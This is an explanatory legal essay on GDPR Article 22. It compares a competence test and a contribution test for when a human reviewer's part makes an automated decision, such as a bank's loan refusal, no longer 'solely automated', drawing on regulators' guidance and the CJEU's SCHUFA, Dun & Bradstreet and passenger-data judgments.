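# Competence and contribution tests for human involvement in automated decisions under the GDPR

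## What Article 22 of the GDPR regulates

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. The GDPR governs how organisations handle personal data and has applied since May 2018. The data subject is the person the decision is about, whose data an organisation processes. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for complying with the GDPR.

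A man applies for a loan through a bank's website. The bank's software estimates from his income, debts and payment history how likely he is to repay, and it recommends a refusal. An employee opens the file, sees the recommendation, clicks "confirm" and moves on to the next file. The bank sends the man a refusal. The employee is a reviewer, a person whom the controller places between a machine's output and the decision. We can ask whether she could have changed the result and whether she added anything to it. The answers can differ, since she may have had full power to approve the loan but never looked at the man's circumstances.

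Under a competence test, a person's part in a decision counts as human involvement if she had the authority and ability to change the decision. Under a contribution test, it counts only if her own assessment helped to determine the decision. Both names are descriptive. Courts do not use them, and the pair has no settled source.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) describe two loan cases. (The Working Party brought together the data protection authorities of the EU countries until the GDPR took effect.) Article 22 does not cover a loan decision that a person makes with the help of a computer-made profile, but it does cover one that an algorithm makes and that is sent out automatically, "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". The case of the employee who clicks "confirm" falls between these two, because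 the employee formally makes the decision but may not meaningfully assess it.

### The three conditions

Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency in the case. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", and it must produce legal effects for the data subject or affect him or her "similarly significantly".

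The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly enough that a credit agency's score can itself be the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A decision can fall under Article 22 without profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. The Working Party gives the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence, which is an automated decision but does not necessarily involve profiling. It would involve profiling if the size of the fine depended on the driver's habits over time.

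A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an organisation cancels a contract or an authority denies housing benefit. The Working Party's examples of decisions with similarly significant effects concern credit, health services, jobs and university admission. Most targeted advertising does not affect people this seriously, though a stream of adverts for high-interest loans to someone already in financial difficulty might. The word "similarly" was not in the older rule that Article 22 replaced, and the Working Party inferred from its addition that the effect must be nearly as serious as a legal one.

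Recital 71 gives as examples the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" and "e-recruiting practices without any ...". (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but create no rights on their own.) There is therefore little doubt that the man's loan refusal meets the conditions about decisions and effects. Whether Article 22 protects him depends on the word "solely".

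### Exceptions, safeguards and the prohibition

A solely automated decision is one that falls within Article 22(1) because no person took part in it in a way that counts. Such a decision can still be lawful under one of three exceptions in Article 22(2):

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject;
- EU or national law authorises it and also lays down suitable safeguards;
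- the data subject has given explicit consent.

The Working Party read "necessary" strictly. The contract exception fails if the controller could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. It may succeed for an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot find suitable candidates without automated initial screening. A bank that uses software to refuse loans automatically would probably try the contract exception first, and would have to show that no less intrusive means would be effective. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which the law may authorise automated decisions.

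Article 22(3) requires a controller that relies on contract or consent to provide safeguards, including at least the data subject's rights to obtain human intervention from the controller, express their view and contest the decision. If the controller relies on a law instead, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held that they include at least the same rights. Under Article 22(4), even a decision that falls under an exception may be based on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion, only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Suitable safeguards must also be in place.

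In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU called Article 22(1) "a prohibition in principle", one that no individual needs to invoke. The article gives the data subject a "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision, which could also be read as a right to object. A bank could then refuse loans by computer until somebody complained, and people who never learned that a computer had decided would have no protection in practice. The Working Party had already rejected this reading. Under recital 71, such decision-making "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which implies that it is not allowed in others, and a prohibition protects people whether or not they do anything. The GDPR also has a separate right to object, in Article 21. The European Commission has since tried to change the CJEU's reading by amending the GDPR, as Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), but the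 amendments are not yet law.

### Before the decision and after it

Under Article 22, human involvement means that an employee takes part in making the decision. If that involvement counts, the decision is not solely automated and the article does not apply. Human intervention is a review by a person, which the data subject may demand after a solely automated decision. This remedy is available only when the decision falls within the article's scope.

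A lenient test for human involvement therefore takes away the right to human intervention. If the employee's click counts as involvement, the man cannot use Article 22(3) to make the bank examine his case, even though nobody there has examined it yet. If the click does not count, the bank needs one of the three exceptions and must give him access to a person who will examine the case. A bank whose employee spends a few seconds on each file can thus owe its customers less than a bank that admits its software decides alone. The Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", which rules out the crudest cases but does not settle how much an employee with real powers must do.

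The two roles are easy to confuse because recital 71 uses "human intervention" for both. Its e-recruiting example concerns the stage before the decision, while the "right to obtain human intervention" is the later remedy. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, also uses the phrase in both senses within a few lines. The Working Party seems to have noticed the problem. Its draft of October 2017 set out what was needed "to qualify as human intervention", according to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. In the final version of February 2018, the same sentence has "human involvement". According to Hunton's summary, the reviewer must also consider any additional information from the data subject. That duty fits a review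 after the decision much better than a step before it, when the data subject has seen no result to respond to.

### What a data subject gains inside the scope

The consequences of the threshold are easiest to see side by side.

| | Solely automated decision | Decision with human involvement that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Unlawful unless contract, law or explicit consent covers it | Any ordinary legal basis under Article 6 is enough |
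| Sensitive data | Extra limits in Article 22(4) | General rules in Article 9 |
| Information from the controller at the outset (Articles 13 and 14) | Existence of automated decision-making, the logic involved, its significance and likely consequences | General information about the processing |
| Information on request (Article 15) | The same details, with an explanation of the result | The personal data and general information about their use |
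| After the decision | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a way to contest | None of these under Article 22; general rights to correct data or object remain |

Controllers must give information about the logic of automated decisions "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22. The phrase leaves open whether they must also give it in other cases.

The CJEU made that duty much more specific in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and it cited trade secrecy as its reason for not disclosing more. An Austrian court found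 this answer inadequate in 2019. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, declined to do so even though the agency had disclosed nothing further, so CK went to court again. The second court noticed that the information the agency had given CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had led to the opposite conclusion.

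The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that the person can follow. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A controller that invokes trade secrets must hand the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which balances the interests in the individual case. Austria could not keep a provision that generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at risk. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

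According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to let the data subject use the rights in Article 22(3), since a person who does not understand the reasons for a decision can hardly contest it effectively. But this reasoning presupposes a solely automated decision. The Austrian authority and courts treated CK's refusal as automated decision-making from the start. The man at the bank, whose file shows an employee's click, would first have to argue that the decision about him was solely automated. To do so he would need to know what the employee did, yet his claim to a full explanation is secure only once he has won that argument. The Working Party tells controllers to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it occurs, in their data protection impact assessments, but the GDPR does not oblige controllers to publish them.

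### Where the rule came from

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traced the rule to the French data protection act of 1978. Under that act, courts could not use an automated profile as a basis for decisions that assessed human behaviour, and public bodies and private firms could not use one as the sole basis for such decisions. The EU adopted the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" such as creditworthiness or conduct. Member states had to grant a right, which they could implement as either a right to object or a prohibition. While drafting the directive, the European Commission gave two reasons for the rule. It feared that powerful institutions would decide about a person solely on the basis of his "data shadow", depriving him of any influence on the outcome.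 It also feared that people would rely too heavily on a machine's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so give up their own responsibility for the decision. The second concern applies to people like the bank employee, who are present and may have full power to decide otherwise. Bygrave accordingly read "solely" to include decisions in which a person is present but "fails to actively exercise any real influence" on the outcome. During the drafting of the GDPR, a committee of the European Parliament proposed to cover profiling based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the legislators kept only "solely".

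## The competence test asks whether a person could change the decision

Under the competence test, a decision is not solely automated if, before it takes effect, a reviewer has the authority to depart from the machine's output and the ability to judge whether she should. A bank employee who clicks "confirm" without reading the file can therefore meet the test, if she had that authority and ability.

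A bank can meet the competence test before its first customer applies, because the test depends on the reviewer's post and working conditions, whatever she does with a particular file. The bank writes into her job description that she may approve a loan against the software's recommendation, trains her to assess credit, lets her see the applicants' data and keeps her caseload manageable. Every decision she then handles has human involvement that counts under the test, including those she approves without reading the file.

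A person can have authority or competence without the other. Authority is a mandate to depart from the output without suffering for it. A clerk who sees that a score is wrong but must still refuse everyone below a threshold has competence but no authority. A new colleague who has permission to overrule the software but doesn't know how it works or what data it used has authority but lacks competence. Competence here covers knowledge of the subject, training on the system and access to the data. It also covers having enough time, because an expert with ten seconds per file cannot use her expertise.

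How strict the test is depends on what it requires beyond a formal power to override the decision. If that power is enough, almost any controller can pass. If reviewers must also have training, time and freedom from pressure, many controllers will fail before anyone examines how their reviewers decide.

### The Working Party's passage, phrase by phrase

The phrase "authority and competence" comes from the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines (final version WP251rev.01). The guidelines do not bind courts, but data protection authorities use them. The few sentences on human involvement do not all support the same test.

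The Working Party first explained that "based solely" means there is no human involvement in the decision process. On that definition alone, any human involvement would take a decision outside Article 22. The Working Party then narrowed this with an example in which a machine in effect recommends an outcome. The decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the recommendation and weighs "other factors" before deciding. Because the person in the example actually does this, the example does not settle whether being able to do it would have been enough.

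The Working Party also warned against fabricated involvement. Its example was someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", and it treated such decisions as solely automated. A supporter of the competence test can read this as describing a person who lacks the power to change the result and so cannot influence it. But "routinely" and "actual" refer to what happens in practice, and the Working Party would not have needed either word if it had meant only people who lack that power. An employee who is free to depart from the profiles but never considers doing so also fits the description quite well.

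Most of the support for the competence test comes from the statement that the controller must ensure that oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the person who carries it out should have the "authority and competence to change the decision". This wording assumes that the person with authority and competence actually does the overseeing, so having such a person available is not enough.

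Finally, the reviewer "should consider all the relevant data" as part of the analysis, which is possible only once a case arrives. This "should" is weaker than the "must" that governs meaningful oversight, but the same word introduces authority and competence, so treating this duty as advice on good practice would mean treating them as advice too. According to the law firm Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, under the October 2017 draft, reviewers were to consider "all the available input and output data". The final version is no longer limited to the system's own data, so a reviewer may have to consider a relevant fact that the system never had.

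For human intervention after a decision, the Working Party again required both power and conduct. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes the Working Party's requirement that the person have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and make a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data". The ICO concluded that similar conditions apply to a reviewer's involvement before a decision and to a review after it.

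The passage's wording therefore best supports a cumulative test, under which human involvement counts only if the reviewer both can change the decision and exercises judgment on it. A controller that relies only on the words "authority and competence" leaves out the sentences before and after them.

### How regulators have filled in the test

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published in 2024 by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists five aspects of a person's participation: authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. It groups its detailed criteria under four headings. The first, "competence", here means a task or power that an organisation has assigned to someone, in the way that a court is competent to hear a case. The AEPD gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole and whose report includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk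 that he will reoffend. A prison officer has no competence in this sense, because a judge makes the decision and the officer only carries it out.

Competence, as the Working Party called it, appears under the heading of preparation and training. To dispute an automated diagnosis, for instance, a person needs to be a health professional in the relevant specialty. The procedure must also let the reviewer step in before the decision takes effect, which may be impossible when a passenger is about to board a flight. She must be able to find out which data the system used and which relevant facts it left out. She also needs enough time for each case. By the AEPD's calculation, someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute.

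Nearly all of these criteria describe powers the reviewer has. Independence does too, because she lacks it if the organisation limits how many outputs she may dispute or makes her worse off for disputing them. Diligence, however, concerns how she uses her powers, so a job description cannot establish it. The AEPD warns that reviewers may defer to the system and rarely or never question its decisions. It recommends continuous review of the process and, in some cases, more than one reviewer.

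In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) also started from the official's ability when it advised the government on software that selects tax returns for manual checks. It said the official who handles a case must know how the automated process works, understand how it shapes the final decision and be able to judge whether the selection was right in that case. The controller must be able to account for this, so that taxpayers can defend themselves in court.

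The authority's later guidance covers what reviewers do in more detail. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft released for consultation in March 2025, has four parts, on the human, technology and design, process, and governance. It consists largely of questions that an organisation can ask itself, though the authority stressed that it is not a checklist.

In the part on the human, the authority says reviewers need the knowledge and skills to make the decision itself, and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. It asks, among other things, whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. If no one can master both the technology and a highly specialised subject, as in some medical decisions, a team can share the work. But an algorithm might flag a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late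 when he had been at the dentist. If reviewers have no room to weigh such facts, the authority wrote, the decision could still count as solely automated.

Under technology and design, the authority discusses automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It suggests ways to keep reviewers alert, such as adding randomly chosen people to the cases the algorithm has flagged. The part on process covers timing, workload, support and reviewers' authority. The authority considers it important that reviewers may overrule an output and that they "actually" do so when necessary. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automatic warning about an employee's performance and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to change anything in it. The part on governance deals with training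 and monitoring, including the override rate, which is the share of machine outputs that reviewers change.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises responses to the authority's draft from government bodies, companies, foundations and academics. Some respondents thought meaningful involvement impossible where nobody can explain the data and the algorithm in understandable terms. On that view, training could not make a reviewer competent to check certain machine learning systems. The draft was less categorical and mentioned techniques under development that may give enough insight. Some respondents thought people should be involved earlier, instead of receiving a finished decision from the algorithm. Others warned that a reviewer's presence can legitimise a system while making the organisation harder to hold to account, because individual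 reviewers take the blame for mistakes that stem from wider choices. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) told the authority that "the mere presence of a human in the loop" is not enough. One suggestion was to let reviewers record disagreement with the algorithm.

The authority published the final guidance in July 2025 and kept the four parts. *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, says the guidance includes genuine authority to override decisions, manageable workloads and monitoring through override rates. The press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says human intervention should "contribute meaningfully" to the decision-making process, which is closer to a contribution test.

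A formal power to change a decision can mean little in practice, as a Polish example used by two regulators shows. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that, according to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change, and that a trainer warned advisers that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to explain themselves.

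A lenient competence test would count these advisers as human involvement and a strict one would not. The EDPS also describes a harder case for the strict version, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 and sent people demands to repay benefits. According to the EDPS, employees had "the theoretical power and understanding" to override the scheme's outputs, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. The EDPS concludes that oversight also requires "fitting intentions", a condition it takes from Sterz and colleagues. A competence test can exclude these employees only if it treats management's demand for volume as a loss of authority. If they had been careless without that demand, the test would count them as human involvement.

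The most recent regulatory text, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), separates operators' power from their conduct more clearly. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and, by its own terms, not a formal test of compliance. Its items on authorisation and time include a task description that explicitly mentions overriding, a power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and a maximum workload per shift. An auditor could confirm most of these from documents. Other items call for records of what operators do, such as how often they override the system and how many errors they detect, including errors the organisation has planted.

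| Source | Criteria that describe a power | Criteria that describe conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Article 29 Working Party | Authority and competence to change the decision | Actual influence on the result; considering all the relevant data |
| AEPD | Assigned authority, training, independence, information, resources, time | Diligence |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, draft guidance | Permission to overrule, knowledge of the subject and the algorithm, manageable workload | Weighing individual circumstances; overruling when necessary |
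| EDPS, checklist | Power to override and to halt the system, workload limit | Errors detected; overrides made; accuracy when tested with planted errors |

### The AI Act and the air-passenger judgment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 appears to put the competence test into law, since the oversight requirements in Articles 26(2) and 14 almost all concern what overseers are able to do. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires providers to build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

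The AI Act demands more for remote biometric identification systems. Before an organisation acts on a match, Article 14(5) generally requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify it separately. The legislators evidently knew how to require people to check a result as well as be able to check it. This does not settle the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. A bank could appoint a well-trained overseer to monitor its credit software and still let the software decide each application alone. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the qualitative side of human oversight.

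In a case about air travel, the CJEU required staff to actually review automated matches, beyond having the power to reject them. Under a 2016 directive, airlines pass passengers' booking data to a special unit in each member state, which screens the data automatically for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that the directive requires individual review of every positive match "by non-automated means". In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It emphasized the review partly because of the screening's error rate. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports the CJEU's figure that five out of six people flagged were flagged wrongly. If staff had the power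 to reject matches but let all of them through, the police would receive five wrongly flagged travellers for every one rightly flagged.

The CJEU therefore required the units to give their staff clear and objective criteria for the review. Staff must check whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and whether the automated screening discriminated. The unit must document the review, and the authorities that receive its result must, where appropriate, prefer it to the automated result. The extracts in *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a page by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), add that the individual review must help limit the system to terrorism and to serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. The court's press release, as carried by IEU Monitoring, also reports a ban on self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention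 or review.

The CJEU was also strict about who may review the later disclosure of stored passenger data. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority must approve the disclosure beforehand. That body must have all the powers the task requires and be free from external influence, so the passenger unit, whose staff may be seconded from the police, cannot approve it. Where the data are more than six months old, the reviewing body must also examine the merits of the request in full.

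The judgment is a guide to Article 22 only by analogy. It concerns a surveillance system with much more serious consequences than a refused loan, and the CJEU also held that the GDPR does not govern the units' own processing under the directive. But when the court had to explain what makes human review a safeguard, it required staff to examine each match.

### The argument for the test, premise by premise

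A controller defending the competence test can begin with the word "solely". If a person has the power to refuse an output before it becomes a decision, the decision happens because she allows it, so it does not rest on automated processing alone. Since the legislators did not adopt the wording "solely or predominantly" during drafting, the controller can also argue that a small human role must be enough.

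Article 22 concerns what a decision is based on, not whether someone could have changed it. If an employee has the power to approve a loan but refuses it without looking at the case, the software's recommendation is the only ground for the refusal. The rejection of "predominantly" shows that the human part may be small, but there still has to be one. Similarly, the EDPS says that a process becomes in effect equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output primarily because an automated system produced it. The EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation, so this is not authority on the meaning of "solely". When a reviewer considers the case and agrees with the software, her own assessment also supports the result, yet the competence test treats her the same as a colleague who looked at nothing.

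The controller's next premise is that a rule on scope has to work in advance. When a bank designs its lending process, it must know whether it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) and what it has to tell applicants. At that point it can check mandates, training records, access rights and caseloads, and so can a supervisory authority. If a decision's legal status depended on how carefully an employee read the file, two identical refusals made on the same afternoon could be treated differently.

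This is a real advantage, but it shrinks as the test becomes stricter. Before launch, a controller can mostly check only what it has written down, and on paper the Polish advisers could override the algorithm. The pressure on them became visible only once the system was running. A competence test that relies on documents would therefore accept the Polish arrangement. To exclude it, the test must look at practice, and it then loses much of its certainty. A controller can also learn something about reviewers' conduct before launch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests trying out the process with reviewers before deployment and finding out how much time they need. It also suggests having them decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing their decisions with that output. Such a trial cannot predict how an employee will treat each file, but it can show whether the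 process leads people to assess cases at all.

The remaining premise is that the law should not penalise accuracy. Suppose the bank's software is wrong in one file out of a thousand. A careful reviewer will agree with it almost every time, so a test that counted changed decisions would classify her as rubber-stamping, or routinely approving outputs without assessing them. The bank would be worse off for having improved its software. The EDPS likewise treats a need for frequent human intervention as a sign that a system is not fit for deployment. The competence test does not depend on how often the reviewer agrees with the software.

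The argument counts against using the override rate as the legal test, but not against testing whether the reviewer assessed the files. A reviewer who reads 500 files and agrees with the software every time has still assessed them. A colleague who approves 500 files unread has the same override rate and, under the competence test, the same legal effect, although he would also have approved a faulty one. Both the EDPS and the Dutch authority recommend planting errors, which can show the difference between the two reviewers. Planted errors are most useful where the software is most accurate, because real mistakes are then so rare that a reviewer could stop checking for months before the results revealed it.

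## The contribution test asks how much a person added to the decision

Under the contribution test, human involvement counts only if the reviewer's own assessment helped to determine the decision. A court applying the test looks at a past decision and asks what it was based on. A bank employee who clicks "confirm" without reading the file fails the test, however much authority and training she has, because nothing she thought about the applicant affected the decision to refuse him.

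To pass the contribution test, a reviewer has to form her own view on the question being decided, which for a loan is whether the applicant can repay it. The decision also has to depend on her view, so that the bank would have decided differently if she had concluded differently. She therefore needs some authority. A clerk who studies every file but must refuse everyone below a threshold adds nothing to the refusals. A reviewer can contribute without training, however. If she misreads a bank statement and refuses the loan for that reason, she has contributed to the decision, though badly.

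### Outcomes, reasons and information

A person can contribute to a decision by changing its outcome, by supplying reasons for it or by bringing in information that the machine lacked. These often go together, but a test based on only one of them could give odd results.

A person's contribution is easiest to observe when it changes the outcome, as when the software recommends refusing a loan and the employee approves it. But if only changed outcomes counted, two files that an employee reviewed with equal care could be classified differently, one as a human decision and the other as solely automated, because she disagreed with the software on only the first. A reviewer who reversed every tenth refusal at random would also pass the test, although nobody had assessed those applicants.

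A person can contribute to a decision by adding reasons for it, even when the outcome stays the same. Suppose the employee reads the man's bank statements, sees that rent takes up most of his income and concludes that he cannot afford the loan. The refusal now rests on her judgment as well as the software's output, and she would have approved the loan if the statements had looked different. The definition of the contribution test uses this sense of contribution.

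It is less clear whether adding information counts as contributing to the decision. The employee might call the man and learn that he has paid off a debt that the software still lists. If she weighs this fact herself, she contributes a reason as well as information. If she only enters it into the software and sends out the new result, she has improved the data, but only the software has evaluated him. An applicant who fills in an online form also supplies information, but that does not make the bank's decision a human one.

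### The SCHUFA judgment step by step

The CJEU came closest to a contribution test in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. It considered how much the machine's output determined the decision, but did not directly ask what a person had added.

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses information about consumers' creditworthiness. It calculates scores that forecast behaviour, such as whether someone will repay a loan, by grouping the person with others who have comparable characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method. It kept the individual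 factors and their weighting secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether a score can itself be a solely automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

Much depended on the Wiesbaden court's findings about lenders. *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (Pikamäe, 2023) gives the fullest account of them, in the opinion that proposes a solution to the judges before they rule. It reports the court's view that a person could in principle still intervene at the lender's stage, and that the lender did not have to rely on the score alone. In practice, lenders generally relied on it to a large extent. They might turn down an applicant with a good score for other reasons, such as a lack of collateral,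 but they refused almost every consumer with a low score, even if the investment otherwise looked profitable.

Because of this asymmetry, the same staff may contribute a good deal to decisions about applicants with good scores and almost nothing to decisions about applicants with low ones. A description of the lender's process as a whole can therefore hide the cases in which only the score counted.

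The evidence for these findings was fairly limited. The Wiesbaden court cited the experience of supervisory authorities, but at the hearing neither SCHUFA nor the Hesse authority could say clearly whether scores tend to predetermine lenders' decisions. The CJEU relied on the referring court's account, so its ruling does not establish that every lender works this way.

On that basis, the CJEU examined the three conditions of Article 22(1). It read "decision" broadly, because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and held that the term covers the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It dealt with "solely" in one paragraph, where it relied on the fact that SCHUFA's activity was profiling and that the question described the scoring as automated, and did not discuss the lender's employees. On the condition about effects, it noted that the lender "draws strongly" on the score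 and that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22(1) where the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit.

Verfassungsblog points out that the CJEU seems to have swapped two of the conditions. The judges examined the score's influence on the lender when they discussed effects, though one would expect that influence to show whether the score was a decision. The swap is easy to miss because they never asked directly how much a person must add.

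"Draws strongly" is also looser than the French wording. In the French version of the question, the lender bases its decision on the score "de manière déterminante" (in a determining way), which is close to the "determining role" in the CJEU's conclusion. A score that a lender takes seriously alongside several other factors is therefore probably not enough. CIPL (2024) summarises the ruling as finding a "close enough connection" between the score and the lender's decision, which captures the reasoning but understates the requirement.

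The CJEU placed the decision at the scoring stage for a practical reason. If only the lender's refusal could be a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The lender might owe her an explanation, but it generally would not have the information. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Its reading puts the duties on the company that knows how the score was produced. It also makes scoring of this kind unlawful unless an exception applies, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one.

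The solution makes the legal status of a score depend on what the customer does with it. An article on Verfassungsblog notes that the same score could be a decision if a bank treats it as the only criterion, but not if another bank weighs it against other facts. This is awkward for credit agencies, which must give people certain information before processing their data, when they may not know how customers will use the score. The article suggests treating credit scores as decisions in every case. It compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

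### The Advocate General's stricter route

Pikamäe had reached the same result nine months earlier, but he said more about the lender's staff. He asked whether the lender's procedure was designed so that the score predetermined the outcome. If it was, he thought it excessively formalistic to say the score was not a decision just because the lender formally granted or refused the credit.

He also read "solely" to mean that automated processing had to be the only element that justified the lender's approach to the applicant. A person could take part without changing this, provided she could not influence the causal link between the automated processing and the final decision. The lender's internal rules and practices would generally have to leave it no leeway in applying the score.

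Taken alone, this resembles a competence test, because it concerns what the lender's staff can do. Yet Pikamäe applied it to a case where, according to the findings, a person could still intervene and the lender was free to consider other things. He concluded, subject to the national court's assessment of the facts, that the lender's act was purely formal. That conclusion makes sense only if settled practice can remove leeway that the rules allow. In a footnote, he cited a view much closer to a contribution test. Blasek, a German author, thought that Article 22 might apply where bank employees do not question automated assessments, and that banks should check such assessments adequately themselves.

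Pikamäe made a similar distinction about SCHUFA's own work. He treated its scores as solely automated because nothing in the referring court's account suggested that an individual human evaluation had played a determining part in them. On that approach, the scores would still have been solely automated if a SCHUFA employee had only entered data.

The CJEU cited four points of the Advocate General's opinion, but none from the passage about the lender's leeway. It also left out a condition in his proposed answer, that the lender must rely on the score as a matter of consistent practice. The judges may have thought leeway irrelevant once they had treated the score itself as the decision. They may also have seen no need to discuss it, given what the Wiesbaden court had found.

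### Did the CJEU change the test for human involvement?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment broadly, to mean that a person's decision is automated if it rests decisively on an earlier automated one, "even if the responsible person has formal and substantive decision-making powers". On this reading, an organisation could give its reviewers everything the AI Act requires and still make solely automated decisions. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* similarly noted that banks could argue before the judgment that a human reviewer kept them outside Article 22 even if she typically followed the score, but that this position "may no longer be tenable".

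If this reading is right, the competence test cannot work as a general rule, because a reviewer could have every power the test requires and still not count as human involvement.

On a narrower reading, the CJEU only moved the decision to an earlier point, from the lender's refusal to SCHUFA's score. No one had suggested that a person took part in calculating the score, so the judges did not need to say what human involvement requires. De Cooman and Dejaer (2024), in *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA*, treat the meaning of "decision" in a multi-stage process and the choice between nominal and effective human control as separate controversies. They also describe the lender's reliance more restrictively, as "(quasi-)exclusive".

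Parts of the judgment support the narrower reading. Paragraph 47, where the CJEU applied the word "solely", concerns SCHUFA's profiling. In paragraph 63, the CJEU discussed the lender's refusal "even assuming" that it falls within Article 22(1), which leaves open whether it does. The CJEU would hardly have left that open if it had just decided that a reviewer's powers are irrelevant. It also did not describe any employee's powers, and the reference to "formal and substantive" powers is Laux and Ruschemeier's interpretation.

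Paragraphs 48 and 50 still give their reading some support. If a low score led to refusal in "almost all cases", lenders must sometimes have granted a loan despite a low score, so someone at the lender was able to do that. The score nevertheless counted as a decision, and a "determining" role need not be exclusive.

The narrower reading better describes what the CJEU decided about "solely", but Laux and Ruschemeier are right about an important consequence. If a lender's employee has full powers but almost never uses them, those powers do not take the score itself outside Article 22. It remains open whether her own refusal is also solely automated. This matters in practice because someone in OQ's position may have rights against SCHUFA under Article 22 but no right to have a person at the bank examine her application.

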